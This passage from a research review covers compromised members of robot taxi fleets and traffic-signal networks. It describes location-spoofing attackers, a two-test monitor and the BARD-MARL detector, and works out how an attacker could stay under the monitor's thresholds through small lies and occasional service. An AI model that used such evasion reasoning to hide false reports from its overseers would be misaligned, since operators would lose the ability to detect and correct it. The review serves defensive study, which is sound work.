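3. They choose targets to cover as many requests as possible. If there is a choice, they prefer requests that an honest vehicle is close to reaching, and then the smallest total lie.
4. An attacker with a target reports that it is at the pickup point, and one without a target reports its true location.

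The attackers know that large lies are easier to detect, but they do not need to know the monitor's scores or thresholds. Francos and colleagues set the distance limit themselves instead of deriving it from what the monitor would accept.

The monitor applies two tests and permanently removes a vehicle that fails either. The location test gives each reported position a trust score between 0 and 1 and averages the scores over 67 minutes. Honest vehicles average 0.763, and the monitor treats a vehicle that averages below 0.673 as adversarial. The conduct test credits a vehicle for completed pickups and penalises it for requests that expire while it holds them or that it should have completed but did not.

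The published settings imply that the location test is nearly useless against the smaller lies, because the expected score falls in proportion to the size of the lie. Even if the largest possible lie scored zero, a lie of 10% would lower the average score by only 0.076, to 0.687. That is still above the threshold, so the test could catch an attacker only through random variation in the scores.

The conduct test has to catch the rest. A vehicle that never picks anyone up reaches the removal threshold after 32 penalties. Each expired request can add two penalties, so the attacker can let at least 16 requests expire before this test removes it.

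Without a monitor, a single attacker could destabilise a fleet of 35 honest vehicles under repeated matching if the distance limit was loose enough. Larger groups of attackers still did lasting harm under tight limits. Using the location and conduct tests together gave the lowest cost and left the fewest attackers active. The location test caught some attackers sooner, and the conduct test eventually caught those that misreported by small amounts. Used alone, the conduct test removed no honest vehicles.

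Francos and colleagues also tested rollout, in which the dispatcher plans ahead by simulating future demand. Rollout assumes that every vehicle will do its assigned job, so undetected attackers make its forecasts wrong and can make it perform worse than the simpler method. Even with the monitor removing attackers, a dispatcher that looked 10 minutes ahead could remain unstable, while one that looked 20 minutes ahead recovered. Rollout did better than repeated matching in a test with 49 honest vehicles and one attacker, where it looked 30 minutes ahead. Spare vehicles helped the fleet clear the backlog from before the attackers were detected.

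A more careful attacker might pass both tests. Under the published settings, each completed pickup offsets nine penalties, so an attacker could stay in the fleet indefinitely if it served one in five of its assigned requests and kept its lies small. Francos and colleagues simulate only attackers that never serve anyone and leave those that sometimes cooperate to future work.

The location test also needs a trustworthy second source for each vehicle's position. In the simulation, the monitor's scores depend on the true position, which a real monitor would not have. The scores come from distributions fitted to recordings of spoofed satellite signals, about 158,000 observations from a flying robot and 69,000 from ground robots. Those recordings show how a receiver behaves when an outsider spoofs its signals. A compromised robot that knows where it is could send fake but normal-looking signal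 data with its false position, and the recordings do not show whether the test would detect this.

### Traffic signals

In adaptive traffic control, each signal chooses its next phase from the queues at its own junction and information from neighbouring ones. Murimi (2026), in *BARD-MARL*, studied simulated grids of 25 and 100 signals that had learned both how to act and which neighbours to listen to. After training, an adversary took over 10%, 20% or 30% of them and used one of four attacks:

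- It reversed the queue readings that the signal's policy received.
- It added random noise to those readings.
- It made the signal show the same phase all the time.
- It made several signals favour the same phase.

Murimi calls these signals Byzantine, but none of the attacks makes a signal send chosen false reports to different neighbours. The first two attacks corrupt what a signal observes, which can affect the information it shares, while the last two change only its actions.

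The detector, BARD-MARL, looks for traffic signals that behave unlike the rest. It summarises how each signal moves between situations and actions, and measures how far the signal's choice of neighbours departs from what the training method assumes. The simple check flags signals with unusual readings. The table gives the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen compromised signal as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, averaged over the three proportions of attackers. Guessing would score 0.5.

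| Attack | BARD-MARL, 25 signals | Simple check, 25 signals | BARD-MARL, 100 signals | Simple check, 100 signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed readings | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Random noise | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Same phase all the time | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Coordinated phase | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The detector worked well only against traffic signals that acted strangely, and only on the larger grid. False readings were much harder to detect. Another version of BARD-MARL scored 0.75 for reversed readings on the small grid but 0.39 on the large one, which is worse than guessing, so an operator could not safely use tests on one grid size to choose a version for another.

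Even the best results would leave an operator with false alarms. With ten of 100 signals stuck on one phase, the detector flagged ten, and on average between seven and eight were correct. The detector was also given the number of signals to flag, which a real operator would not know.

Murimi then cut the learned communication links to the suspects without retraining the other signals. This helped in some conditions but did not meet the success criteria set in advance across all of them, and it made traffic control significantly worse in one condition with random noise. Cutting links also deprives honest signals of information they learned to rely on, including information from neighbours flagged by mistake, and a compromised signal still controls the lights at its own junction.

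### Simulations, hardware tests and real incidents

The collisions, missed objects and cancelled trips described above all happened in simulation, though some of the inputs were real. Tu and colleagues started from LiDAR recordings from self-driving vehicles but simulated what the other vehicles in each scene would have seen. The San Francisco studies used real taxi demand with simulated vehicles.

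Most of the hardware evidence concerns deceived sensors. Francos and colleagues cite successful satellite-spoofing attacks on autonomous vehicles and drones, including some that took complete control of the vehicle's movement. These attacks show that an outsider can make a machine wrong about its own position, but they don't show how a team would respond to that machine's reports. The closest hardware test of false messages within a team is Wu and colleagues' attack on the links between robots, which altered learned messages in transit without compromising the sender.

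There is also some evidence that an adversary could take over a member. Tu and colleagues cite a 2016 report that hackers controlled a Tesla's brakes from 12 miles away and a 2018 report that researchers found 14 vulnerabilities in BMW cars. Neither case involved misleading other vehicles.

None of these studies reports a confirmed incident in which a compromised member's false reports harmed a working platoon, shared-perception system, robot fleet or network of traffic signals. This is only weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, because their effects can look like ordinary faults. A vehicle might miss a pickup because of a false report, congestion, broken hardware or a lost connection, and a dispatcher who sees only the missed pickup cannot tell which caused it.
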